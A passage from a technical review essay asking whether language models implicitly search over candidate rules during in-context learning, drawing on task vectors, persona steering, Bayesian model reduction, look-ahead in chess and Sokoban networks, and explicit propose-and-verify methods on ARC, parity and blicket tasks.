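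Yang and colleagues found better vectors by training them directly. In Llama 3.1 8B, a trained vector added at an early layer matched or beat a prompt with eight examples, on average over seven tasks such as naming capitals and giving antonyms. So a single vector can be enough to make the model perform a task. But this doesn't show that the model compared possible tasks, such as antonyms and capitals, before selecting one. A trained vector may also be unlike anything the model produces when it processes examples.

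Yan and colleagues looked for mixtures in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used 12 word tasks, such as antonyms and English-to-French translation, and made unfamiliar versions by altering the input or the answer unnaturally. As examples accumulated, the activations for ordinary tasks moved towards the correct task vector, most clearly in the middle layers. Gemma 3 4B was an exception. The activations for the altered tasks stayed nearly at right angles to the task vectors. This resembles the result in the small networks, but the researchers did no interventions on the pretrained models, and nobody knows exactly which tasks were in the models' training data.

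Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, did intervene in a language model. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say certain statements, after up to 128 examples answered in the manner of, for instance, a psychopath. They also steered the model by adding a vector for that persona to its activations. Their formula for the log-odds that the model answers in character is

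log-odds = b + am + γN^(1−α),

where b is the log-odds at the start, m is the strength of the steering, N is the number of examples, and a, γ and α are fitted numbers. Steering acts like a change in the prior, while examples act like evidence. With made-up values of b = −4, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the model would need 16 examples to reach even odds. Steering with a strength of 1 would reduce that to 4.

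The formula predicted held-out results with an average correlation of 0.98, and also predicted how many examples it would take for the model to adopt the persona. Half of the statements called for "yes" and half for "no", so the vector can't have worked just by making "yes" more likely.

This makes it the most direct evidence that something like a prior can be changed inside a language model. But the same curve would appear if steering and examples both changed a single internal score, without the model comparing candidates. Discounting later examples also departs from standard Bayesian updating, which counts independent examples fully. The formula fits average behaviour better than individual answers, and steering had no clear effect on another model, Phi-4-mini.

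Yan and colleagues used the same persona data to read out the weights of three candidates at once. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 statements by one persona, followed by the cue "Another statement about myself:". With no statements, that persona's weight was about one third. With 128, it was 0.95, and the other two weights were almost zero. The final weights aren't surprising, because the vectors come from averages over each persona's statements. The intermediate weights would be a better test, but there is no exact posterior to compare them with.

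*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searches Gemma 2 9B for groups of features that form a triangle or a similar shape with more corners, without naming the candidates in advance. If the corners stand for candidates, a position inside the shape should predict the next token better than any single feature. Five of 13 groups passed at least one version of this test, and none of three random groups did.

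Only one of those five groups also responded to steering. It seemed to separate text in the first, second and third person. Its steering score was 0.42, not far above the 0.36 of the best random group. It passed the prediction test near the corners but failed in the interior, where several candidates would have substantial weight. Levinson calls the findings preliminary, which seems right.

In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) found what looks like a sudden choice instead of a gradual reweighting. They gave four language models multiple-choice questions and applied each model's final output step to its intermediate layers. Accuracy stayed near the 25% expected from guessing until a particular layer, where it jumped, from 26% to 87% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on commonsense questions. However, they tracked the letters A to D, so the model might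 have favoured one answer's content for many layers before converting it into a letter. The change was less sharp when they labelled the options with Roman numerals, which suggests that labels play a part.

Working with dice and Markov chains, Yan and colleagues read the weights of several candidates, changed them, and checked the new predictions against Bayes' rule. No single experiment has done all three in a language model, and they say that causal tests of this kind in pretrained models remain to be done. Bigelow and colleagues come closest, but their formula has only two candidates, a persona and everything else. A stronger test would start with a prompt that fits several rules, raise the weight of the second-ranked rule, and see whether the model switches to it sooner when a new example counts against the top-ranked one.

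## How does this differ from explicit model selection?

That last experiment would be easy in an explicit procedure, because the second-ranked rule and its weight are entries in a list, and a researcher can change the weight and observe the effect. Friston and colleagues built such a procedure for the three-ball game, in which a simulated agent must discover what determines the correct colour.

### The explicit procedure, step by step

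Most of the narrowing happened before the game began. There are 432 combinations of ball colours, places to look and colours to choose. A rule could in principle mark each one correct or incorrect, which gives 2⁴³² possible rules. The researchers cut this number down with three assumptions about what a sensible rule looks like:

1. Every arrangement of the balls has exactly one correct response. This leaves 16²⁷ rules, or about 3 × 10³².
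2. The correct colour is always the colour of one of the three balls. This leaves 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion.
3. The colour of one particular ball determines which ball to copy. This leaves 3 × 3³ = 81, including a few duplicates.

The agent then scores the 81 rules without replaying the game for each one. It keeps a single table that counts how often each combination led to each result, and computes every rule's marginal likelihood from that table. This method is called Bayesian model reduction because each rule is a reduced version of one large parent model.

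The coin example shows how it works. A parent class in which all biases are equally likely behaves as if it had already seen one head and one tail. After 8 real heads and 2 real tails, its counts are 9 and 3. A narrower class that expects biases near one half might start with 10 heads and 10 tails. Its counts after the same tosses are

9 + 10 − 1 = 18 heads and 3 + 10 − 1 = 12 tails,

so nobody has to go back to the tosses themselves. The marginal likelihood of a class is B(counts after)/B(counts before), where B(a, b) = (a − 1)!(b − 1)!/(a + b − 1)!. For the parent this is 1/495, as before, and for the narrower class it is about 1/674. The data therefore favour the parent by about 1.4 to 1.

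The agent also chooses its own evidence. It can see only one ball at a time, and before each move it estimates how much the possible outcomes would change its probabilities for the rules. A guess that would have the same result under every surviving rule can't help distinguish them. Early in the game the agent guesses on almost every move, since wrong answers are informative too. It needed 19.4 trials on average to find the rule. Without credit for learning about the rules and their parameters, it needed 28.5, and without credit for any kind of information, it failed to find the rule within 64 trials in about half of the games.

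The last step is commitment. Once the leading rule passes the threshold described earlier, the agent stops experimenting and plays for correct answers.

Friston and colleagues call the choice of the model space "an outstanding issue". Their agent already knew how the game worked, apart from which choices counted as correct. If the true rule had used the colours of two balls to decide which one to copy, no amount of evidence would have led the agent to it, because the rule wouldn't have been among its hypotheses. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, likewise describe choosing the right kind of model as "an open problem". So explicit methods, like neural networks, have a limited hypothesis space, but the limits of an explicit method are easier to see.

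### Feature by feature

| Feature | Agent in the ball game | Transformer reading a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Can we inspect the candidates? | Yes | Partly, in small networks with a few known tasks |
| Does each candidate have its own score? | Yes, computed from shared counts | Something close to it in small networks, unknown in language models |
| Can we add or remove a candidate? | Yes, by editing the list | Steering can strengthen one, but adding one usually takes more training or a description in the prompt |
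| Does the search run longer on harder problems? | Yes, until the threshold | No, the number of layers is fixed |
| Can it build new candidates from parts? | No | Sometimes |
| Does it choose its evidence? | Yes | Not within one forward pass |

Explicit model selection differs from a forward pass in running time mainly when the evidence is fixed. An explicit procedure can keep working through a longer list of candidates, while a forward pass ends at the last layer. The agent found the rule after nine trials in its quickest games and needed more than 40 in some others, but it spent that extra time collecting observations. A transformer also does more computation when the prompt contains more examples, so this variation doesn't distinguish the two.

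The network may be better than this agent at building candidates from parts, because the agent's list never grows. Transformers trained on enough regression tasks could solve new ones, although a network trained on lines and waves didn't learn to add them together. Other explicit methods, such as those that write programs, can also build new candidates.

Friston and colleagues argue that a system can learn to infer but that "one cannot learn to be curious". They reason that the value of an observation depends on what the agent already believes, so no fixed mapping from observations to actions can capture it. I think this is too strong for a network that reads the whole history of a game, because the best next question could be a fixed function of that history. But in an ordinary prompt, someone else has already chosen the examples, so the model does not choose what it observes.

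### What counts as search?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of possible outputs, plans or similar for the ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Much of the argument about search inside networks starts from this definition. For a language model searching over hypotheses, the space would contain the hypotheses and the objective would be how well each one fits the prompt.

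This definition is about internal structure, so good results alone don't show that a system meets it. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so, because its designer already did. Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers are generally like the bottle cap, since training optimized them but they don't optimize anything themselves.

The definition also applies more clearly to choosing a single hypothesis than to averaging over several. A network that averages the predictions of every hypothesis, weighted by posterior probability, never selects one. It could therefore search over hypotheses implicitly, as we have used the term, without clearly being an optimizer under this definition.

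In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger called optimization "notoriously difficult to define" and described the 2019 definition as a mechanistic one. Defenders of the definition have since conceded that a powerful network is more likely to do something weirder than literal explicit search. They still use explicit search as a model because they can't derive predictions from "something weirder", whereas a specific model can be useful for prediction even if it is literally false. This is a reasonable research strategy, but it means the definition's popularity isn't evidence that networks satisfy it.

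*Searching for Searching for Search* tries to define search in a way that covers every reasonable case, but the resulting definition is so broad that the essay calls it "useless". Part of the difficulty is that there is no clear line between searching and following fixed rules. A thermostat just reacts to the temperature, but we could also describe it as searching over two options, "up" and "down". The essay suggests looking for smaller steps instead, such as generating, evaluating, comparing and eliminating options. These are easier to test for, and most of them have a counterpart in the ball game.

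### Does every candidate need its own circuit?

One argument against search in a single forward pass is that the network would need a separate copy of the scoring circuit for each rule. To score 81 rules at one token position, it would need 81 copies, because it can't run 81 different inputs through the same weights at that position. It also can't use a single circuit to score the rules one after another, because each layer has its own weights. Training would have to build every copy separately, which seems unlikely.

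An informal test on GPT-4 Turbo, which is now very old, gave this some support. The model had to pick the highest-scoring item from a list and answer immediately. It did much better when the instructions came before the list, so that it could score each item while reading. But when the instructions came last, it also struggled to score a single item, so this test can't isolate the difficulty of comparing items.

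The argument is right that a network can't reuse a circuit freely, but it overstates the cost in three ways.

Candidates can share most of the work. For a coin with chance of heads p, the log-likelihood after h heads and t tails is

h log p + t log(1 − p).

A network only has to count heads and tails once. Each extra coin then adds only two weights, log p and log(1 − p), and one layer can score all 81 coins in a single multiplication. The agent in the ball game uses the same shortcut when it scores every rule from one table.

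A transformer also applies the same weights at every position. If different candidates are at different positions, one circuit can score all of them in parallel. This helps when the prompt lists the candidates, or when the input has a natural position for each one. It helps less with a rule like "add 4", which has no position of its own in a list of examples.

Several layers together can cover many candidates without handling each one separately. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) study transformers that look for a path through a graph, a set of points joined by one-way links. If each point's position already records which points it can reach in four steps, one more layer can combine these records to cover eight. They prove that a transformer with k ≥ 3 layers can look ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, which is 9 steps for six layers and 129 for ten. If every point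 had three outgoing links, there would be 19,683 nine-step routes from each point, but the network wouldn't need a separate circuit for each route.

This works because routes overlap, but competing rules may have less in common. The proof about look-ahead shows only that suitable weights exist. The proof that training finds such weights covers a two-layer network that writes out its search one step at a time, and it requires carefully chosen training data. Training may not find suitable weights even when they exist. The networks that failed on rules of the form ax + b could in principle have calculated a and b without scoring every rule.

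The wiring argument makes it unlikely that a forward pass searches a long list of unrelated candidates, but it doesn't rule out a search over candidates that share structure.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

The best-studied case of something like search in a single forward pass comes from chess. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network without the explicit search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and each of the 64 squares serves as a token.

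The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. Each has a single best line, consisting of the player's move, the opponent's reply, the player's next move and sometimes more. If the network looks ahead, the square where the third move will land should already matter before the first move. To test this, they changed each board slightly and copied the activations for one square from the altered board into a run on the original. Doing this at the third move's square in a middle layer reduced the log-odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. Doing it at the most influential square with no obvious role in each puzzle reduced them by only 0.55 on average.

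One attention head often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's. The researchers set only the number controlling this link to zero, one of about 1.5 million such numbers. In more than 10% of puzzles, this reduced the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5. A probe also predicted the third move's destination square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

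This is strong evidence that the network uses information about future moves. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play and didn't test whether the network compares several lines, which they say is "what one might call *search*".

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined that question using 609 puzzles with two about equally good first moves. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as we would expect if the two were competing. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had found seemed to handle each line separately. It also carried information about the fifth and seventh moves, though the evidence for the seventh was weak. So one set of weights handled two candidates at once, which can't happen at a single position according to the wiring argument. It was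 possible here because the moves are on different squares. Cruz acknowledges that the results can't separate real planning from "sophisticated pattern matching".

A network may not choose the best candidate even if it finds it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer of the same network preferred the right move but the final output didn't. Look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, and nearly half of the winning lines ended in checkmate. The network also has a separate output that estimates the chance of winning. In 97% of cases, this output rated the position after the right move above the position after the move the network chose.

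The late layers seem to favour safe play. When the researchers adjusted the activations to weaken this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Running Leela's explicit search for long enough also recovered the right moves. Unlike in the ball game, where the scores determine which rule the agent selects, something else can override the scores in this network. A researcher who found scored hypotheses inside a language model would therefore still have to check that its answers depend on those scores.

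### Plans in other networks

A network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets, comes closer to an ordinary search algorithm. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered it in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and found that particular parts of its internal state store future moves. The network extends plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a plan hits an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so an alternative can emerge. This amounts to building candidates from parts, rejecting some and trying others. However, the network is recurrent, meaning it applies the same weights repeatedly, which a standard transformer can't do in one forward pass.

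The evidence from language models is more modest. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) separates information about a future word that a probe can detect from information that affects what the model writes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts only the second kind as planning, and also requires the plan to shape the words leading up to the planned one. For example, when a sentence should end in "an accountant", features for "accountant" in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model were active before the article and helped the model choose "an" over "a". Switching them off made the model worse at examples that needed "an". When the models wrote rhyming couplets, they often represented a possible rhyme early, but even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead.

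A plan for one word is evidence of look-ahead but not yet of selection, because it involves a single candidate and doesn't show that the model compared "accountant" with "bookkeeper".

### Search, amortised inference or retrieval?

Researchers could describe the same forward pass as effectively a search, as amortised inference, or as retrieval and blending. These descriptions lead to different predictions for at least some experiments.

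If a language model is searching, several candidates should be active at once, each with a score that changes as evidence arrives and affects the output. When a new example rules out the top candidate, the next best should replace it. A limit on depth would be another sign of search. If a network combines steps the way Ma and Sojoudi describe, its accuracy should drop once a problem needs more steps than its layers allow, even if similar problems were common in training. The Sokoban network fits this description best, and the chess network fits it fairly well.

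On the amortised view, the search happened during training, and the forward pass only produces the result. We would then expect good answers on familiar kinds of problem, worse ones further from the training data, and no trace of candidates that the network considered and rejected. This seems to me the best default for rules like "add 4", because nobody has found such rejected candidates in a language model. But both views can be true. Leela's network learned from the results of explicit searches by an earlier version, which is amortisation, and it still learned to look ahead.

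If the network retrieves and blends, it mixes the answers from familiar tasks that the prompt resembles. Mixing task vectors could work like this. Retrieval would weight each task by how closely the prompt resembles it, whereas Bayesian inference would weight each task by how well it fits the examples. A good test is a prompt that looks like one task but whose examples fit another much better, because retrieval would favour the first task and Bayesian inference the second.

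Feder and Urbanke took a network trained on two coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and tested it on an unfamiliar coin with a bias of 0.4. Blending two parts 0.2 with one part 0.8 would have matched the new coin exactly, but the network's error was close to that of a Bayesian who knew only the two training coins. This counts against simple blending in that network. The evidence from larger models is less favourable to inference, because success on a task was a poor predictor of success on the same task with the 0s and 1s swapped.

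Some of the disagreement is only about words. Two people could accept everything Yan and colleagues found in their small networks and still disagree about whether to call it search, and no further experiment on those networks would settle it. We don't yet have equivalent findings for language models.

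## Does writing hypotheses out and testing them work better?

If a forward pass already worked through the possible rules and picked the best one, asking the same model to write down candidate rules and check them would help little. Since 2023, experiments have mostly found that it helps a lot. But these experiments usually also give the model more attempts, and often have a computer apply the finished rule in the model's place, so the higher scores may not come from better searching.

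### Proposing a rule and applying it

*Hypothesis Search*, an early example of the approach, tested GPT-4 on 100 puzzles from ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out how the first grid in each pair turns into the second, then do the same to a new grid. The method has five steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 64 candidate rules in English.
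2. It condenses them into eight.
3. It writes eight Python programs for each of the eight.
4. A computer runs the programs on the example pairs. If none gets every pair right, GPT-4 sees the errors and revises its programs, up to three times.
5. The program that gets the most pairs right produces the answer.

This solved 30 puzzles, compared with 17 when GPT-4 answered directly. Writing 64 programs without any English rules solved 23. The English rules probably contributed less than the revisions, because the full method solved only 24 puzzles before GPT-4 revised anything. The rules helped more on an easier set of tasks, where the model had to work out how one list of numbers becomes another. GPT-4 solved 31% of those tasks directly, 59% with 64 programs, and 69% with 64 programs that each followed an English rule.

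The researchers also gave GPT-4 correct rules that people had written for the ARC puzzles. When it produced the new grid directly, it solved 19, barely more than without the rule. When it turned the rule into a program first, it solved 45. GPT-4 often failed even when it didn't have to search for the rule, so its 17% isn't a reliable measure of how well it searches.

*Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) also found that GPT-4 was better at proposing rules than at applying them. GPT-4 proposed up to five rules at a time, a program scored each one by the share of examples it got right, and GPT-4 then revised the best one after seeing its errors. In one task, MiniSCAN, the model sees 14 made-up commands translated into sequences of colours and has to infer the grammar. When GPT-4 answered directly, it translated 61.7% of new commands correctly but never got every command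 in a task right. When it wrote grammar rules and a parser applied them, it got a perfect score on 85% of the tasks. When it had to apply its own rules, it got a perfect score on almost none.

On small ARC-style puzzles, GPT-4 got 33.1% of the new grids right when it answered directly and 18.7% when it used written rules, though the share of tasks with a perfect score was about the same (13.8% and 14.6%). Qiu and colleagues suggest that some of these puzzles depend on matching patterns. If so, the model was using regularities in its forward pass that it couldn't put into a rule.

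When a rule failed, GPT-4 tended to patch it with an exception instead of starting again. In one case, "remove the value 2" became "remove the value 6 if it is present, otherwise remove the value 2". Bayesian Occam's razor would penalize the added complexity, but this procedure scored rules only by their errors on the examples.

GPT-4 is now very old, and newer models apply rules much more reliably. The distinction still matters for interpreting newer results, because in most of them a computer also runs the finished rule.

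### Which step loses the right rule?

*Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction* (Parab, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested the five-step method on 100 list tasks that people had also attempted, and checked each step separately. The method learned about as fast as people and beat models that wrote a program directly. However, it had an advantage over those models because it can use up to 257 model calls for one task (64 to propose rules, one to condense them, and up to 192 to write and revise programs).

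At least one of the 64 proposed rules was correct in 46.4% of trials. Early trials, when the model had seen few examples and many rules still fitted, lower this figure. Condensing the list to eight then removed 26% of the correct rules. When a correct rule remained, the final program gave the right answer on a new example 95.9% of the time. Parab and colleagues conclude that proposing rules is the main bottleneck.

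But even when neither list contained a correct rule, the final program was right 37% of the time. The model was working from a wrong rule and the examples, so it must have done some of the inference while writing code. The list of 64 English rules is therefore an incomplete record of what the system considered.

### Finding a program from 200 examples

The largest gains come from Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*. ERM stands for empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the candidate that makes the fewest errors on the available data. Their method, LLM-PV (for "propose and verify"), is simpler than the five-step one:

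1. Take 200 labelled examples and split them in half.
2. Show a language model the first 100 and ask for a short Python function that explains them. Do this up to five times.
3. Throw out duplicates and programs that don't run.
4. Run the remaining programs on the other 100 examples and keep the one with the fewest errors.

The model never learns how its programs did on the second half, so it can't tailor them to those examples.

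The researchers tried 13 yes-or-no tasks on inputs of 100 symbols, with equal numbers of each answer, so guessing scores 50%. In the parity tasks, the answer depends on whether the number of 1s at certain positions is odd or even. Other tasks ask whether a string is a palindrome, whether its brackets balance, or whether a 100-digit number is prime. For comparison, they trained networks with one to two billion parameters on the same 200 examples, both from scratch and by fine-tuning. They also tested in-context learning by putting all 200 examples in a prompt and asking for the label of one new input. The table gives percent accuracy on new inputs. "Tools" means that GPT-5 could write and run code.

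| Task | Best trained network | GPT-5 gives labels, no tools | GPT-5 gives labels, tools | LLM-PV with GPT-5, no tools | LLM-PV with GPT-5, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all 100 bits | 52.2 | 82 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Parity of the first 50 bits | 51.3 | 66 | 88 | 51.1 | 100 |
| Parity of 3 hidden bits | 54.3 | 47 | 75 | 50.1 | 100 |
| Parity of 10 hidden bits | 51.3 | 47 | 79 | 50.4 | 100 |
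| Contains a fixed pattern | 61.5 | 55 | 51 | 78.4 | 100 |
| Palindrome | 51.6 | 79 | 91 | 50.0 | 100 |
| Balanced brackets | 52.7 | 57 | 59 | 79.9 | 100 |
| Prime number | 58.9 | 55 | 62 | 52.9 | 100 |
| Parity of a SHA-256 hash | 51.2 | 44 | 46 | 50.2 | 50.1 |

With tools, LLM-PV scored 100% on 10 of the 13 tasks. The researchers tested in-context learning on only 100 inputs per task, so its scores could easily be 10 points off, and a score between about 40% and 60% could come from guessing.

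In a separate test, the researchers gave each method 200 examples, each ten symbols long, then tested it on inputs of up to 100 symbols. The trained networks' accuracy dropped towards 50%, while LLM-PV often found a program that worked at any length.

The advantage mostly disappeared on ordinary tables of data, where there may be no short exact rule to find. LLM-PV had the best average on one of five datasets. TabPFN, the prior-data fitted network mentioned earlier, had the best average on two, using amortised inference and no written hypotheses.

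### Why the trained networks failed

There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten hidden positions out of 100. Each example rules out roughly half of the wrong combinations, so in principle about 44 examples are enough to identify the right one. LLM-PV scored 49.3% with ten examples, which leave about 17 billion combinations, and 100% with 100 examples. A network with 75 million parameters fitted nearly all of its 100,000 training examples but scored 50.7% on new inputs.

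Parity is hard for gradient descent because there are almost no small improvements to follow. A candidate with nine of the ten positions right agrees with the correct answer only half the time, no better than a random guess.

Singhal and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. Let N be the number of possible rules, and suppose that training sees each new example only through a gradient value rounded to b bits. To get at least three quarters of new inputs right with high probability, the training needs at least on the order of

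√N / 2ᵇ

fresh examples. Choosing the best program from a full list needs a number that grows only with log N. For ten hidden bits, √N is about 4.2 million and log₂ N is about 44.

The bound explains the direction of the result better than its size. The minimum falls to about 16,000 examples with rounding to 8 bits and to about 63 with rounding to 16 bits (ignoring a constant factor that the bound leaves open), so the bound doesn't rule out success with 100,000 examples at ordinary precision. It also gives no useful limit for the parity of all 100 bits, because there is only one such rule, even though the trained networks failed on that too. The bound still shows that a short program can be easy to identify from data but very hard to reach by gradient descent, which is a problem for the idea that training itself searches for simple programs.

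### A prior over programs, with explicit selection

There are about 10²¹ ten-character strings of the 128 ASCII characters, and few useful Python programs are that short. Checking a program takes a fraction of a second, so the difficulty is finding one worth checking. In LLM-PV, the language model finds candidates by giving most of its probability to short programs that account for the examples.

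If each attempt has a probability p of producing a good program, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 10⁻²¹, no practical number of attempts will help. If p is 0.5, five attempts all fail only about 3% of the time, and the explicit step only has to recognise a good program among them. A program that is wrong on 10% of inputs would get all 100 held-out examples right about once in 38,000 tries.

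This is why the researchers call the model a prior over programs. Strictly speaking, its proposals already depend on the first 100 examples, so they are a prior only with respect to the second 100. The selection is as explicit as in the ball game, because anyone can read the list of up to five programs and their scores. *Revisiting ERM in the LLM Era* (Galanti, 2026), an account by one of the researchers, stresses that the model doesn't need to be trusted as a predictor, because the held-out data determine which program is chosen.

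Without tools, GPT-5 could still propose five programs, and the researchers still checked them on held-out data, but it reached 100% only on the parity of all 100 bits. A program that solves the version with ten hidden bits has to specify their positions. GPT-5 can't have learned the right ten in training, so it has to compute them from the examples. With tools, it can write code to do that before it submits anything, so a single "proposal" may contain a long search. Singhal and colleagues agree that much of the gain comes from this kind of programmatic search.

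GPT-5 without tools may have suspected that the rule was a parity but been unable to work out which positions it used. In our terms, it would have found the hypothesis class but not the hypothesis, whereas in the wind tunnels identifying the class was usually harder. The published scores can't confirm whether this happened, because a parity over the wrong positions scores 50%, the same as any other wrong program.

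Without tools, writing programs wasn't consistently better than predicting labels. GPT-5 got 79% of palindromes right when it labelled them one at a time, but its programs got 50% right. On balanced brackets, the programs did better.

Some of the gap with tools comes from having several attempts. On ten hidden bits, GPT-5 labelled 79% of inputs correctly. If it found the rule on some inputs and guessed on the rest, it must have found the rule about 58% of the time. Five attempts at that rate would include at least one success 99% of the time, and the held-out examples would show which attempt was right. Retrying and checking could therefore explain the whole gap on this task, but not on the fixed-pattern task, where labels were no better than guessing and programs were perfect. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model, also showed a large gap with tools on ten hidden bits, scoring 45% when it gave labels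 and 100% when it wrote programs.

Testing candidates doesn't help much if the candidates are poor. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates, recombines and scores Boolean formulas, reached 87.1% on palindromes but only 54% on ten hidden bits. Two systems that automate machine-learning research, both using GPT-5 with tools, stayed near 50% on most tasks because they looked for good trained predictors instead of exact rules.

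The model's prior fails on the SHA-256 task. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns its input into 256 random-looking bits, and the label is the parity of those bits. Python has a library function for SHA-256, so the correct program is only a line or two long and would pass the held-out test if the model tried it, but nothing in the examples suggests trying it. Galanti instead attributes the failure to the lack of any short structure to exploit. LLM-PV also didn't reliably find the exact rule on another altered task, deciding whether a number plus 47 is prime, where it scored 80.6%.

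### Logic programs and weak tests

*ALBI* applies the same division of labour to logic programs, which are sets of rules such as "X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of someone who is a parent of Y". In each round, the model writes three candidate programs and a logic interpreter tests them on positive and negative examples. If all three fail, the model receives some counterexamples and feedback on whether its best candidate was too general or too specific, then tries again. ALBI can also keep a rule that covers some of the positive examples and none of the negative ones, then look for further rules to cover the rest.

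Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each solved all 30 tasks, in 1.4 to 1.7 rounds on average. Popper, a conventional solver that systematically rules out parts of the hypothesis space after each failure, also solved all 30. It averaged 6.8 rounds but took only 82 seconds per task, compared with 334 to 1,632 seconds for the language models. The tasks came from Popper's own benchmark. Because every system solved all of them, the results can't show which would do better on harder problems.

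The researchers then replaced meaningful names such as "parent" with labels such as "p1". The models still solved every task, but took 1.9 to 2.6 rounds, and the share of tasks needing more than one round rose from about 40% to 57%. So the names had helped the models guess well, and the feedback made up for losing them. All three models also reasoned at length before writing anything, so they may have rejected many candidates even when they succeeded in the first round.

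A wrong hypothesis can pass explicit tests. In one case, after GPT 5.4 Pro had found a correct program for a task about how pointers work in computer code, the system asked it for a simpler version. The simpler program passed every test but was wrong. The task had no negative examples, so the tests could not expose a rule that was too general.

*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* found a similar problem in data about people. An earlier method had produced the rule that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" marks a speaker in the US Congress as a Republican. The rule predicted well only because of which party held the majority during most of the speeches, and in some sessions the effect was reversed. The newer system proposes a hypothesis, runs statistical tests that can control for other factors, and revises it. When data scientists reviewed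 the results, fewer than 5% of its accepted hypotheses were false, compared with 20% to 25% for earlier methods. Since language models proposed the hypotheses in both cases, better testing probably explains much of the difference.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a long chain of text before it answers, and it can propose and reject candidates there without anyone organising the process. Singhal and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5 received 100 numbers of 100 digits each, labelled by whether they were prime. According to its trace, it first tried simple rules about the digits, and when these failed it tried rules about remainders and then a standard test for primes, which matched every label. This is much closer to the explicit procedure than a single forward pass is, although the model itself chooses the candidates and when to reject them.

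Causal puzzles make this easier to measure because the list of hypotheses is short. In the "blicket detector", a task from child psychology, a machine lights up when certain objects are on it. The learner has to find out which objects matter, and whether the machine needs all of them (an AND rule) or any one of them (an OR rule). If two of four objects matter under an OR rule, testing each object alone reveals both the objects and the rule. Under an AND rule, the machine doesn't light up in any of those four tests, so the learner has to try combinations.

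*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2025 finding that language models reliably inferred OR rules but failed on AND rules, much as adults tend to. In 2025, GX-Chen and colleagues reduced this bias by having the model write out hypotheses and explicitly eliminate those that the evidence contradicted. The models could therefore use an AND rule once it was written out, but they gave it too little weight by default.

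*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) used a version of the task with 32 possible explanations, in which the learner chose every test. To succeed, the learner had to identify both the right objects and the right rule.

| Learner | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| People | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
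| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

The two DeepSeek models come closest here to a comparison between reasoning and answering directly. The reasoning model did far better on both rules, and the chat model succeeded only once on AND rules, about as often as random guessing would. GPT-5 shows almost none of the bias and did better than the average person. Each rule had only six different puzzles, each repeated four times, so the counts are less precise than they look.

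A learner can also waste its tests. In Peter Wason's classic experiment, people are told that the numbers 2, 4, 6 follow a hidden rule. Someone who suspects "add two" and tests only sequences like 8, 10, 12 will never discover that any increasing sequence fits. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) looks for this habit in language models by having them alternate between guessing a rule and testing an example, then counting how many tests conflict with the current guess. Learners who plan tests also need to see the results of those tests. Samiei and colleagues had some people plan tests but showed them the results of someone else's tests. With AND rules, these people identified the right objects only 12% of the time, compared with 45% for people who just watched and 69% for those who saw their own results. Scores were generally higher with OR rules.

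Reasoning has therefore narrowed the gap on small problems. It closed most of the gap for GPT-5 on the causal puzzles, and, as described earlier, it brought two open models close to the exact posterior when the prompt listed the hypotheses. GPT-4o did worse when it reasoned aloud about self-inverse rules, but it wasn't trained to reason at length. The gap remained wide on the parity tasks, where GPT-5 could reason but had no tools, and did no better than guessing on hidden bits. Working out ten positions from 100 strings of 100 bits takes thousands of small steps, which are better done by code. Neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro is a leading model any more, so the gap may have narrowed since.

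### Weak search or good candidates?

These gains could be evidence that implicit search is weak. The example pairs in the ARC puzzles contain no errors, so a Bayesian would give zero probability to any rule that contradicts one of them. GPT-4 wrote many such rules, which the method depends on filtering out, so its written proposals, at least, can't be the result of a finished search.

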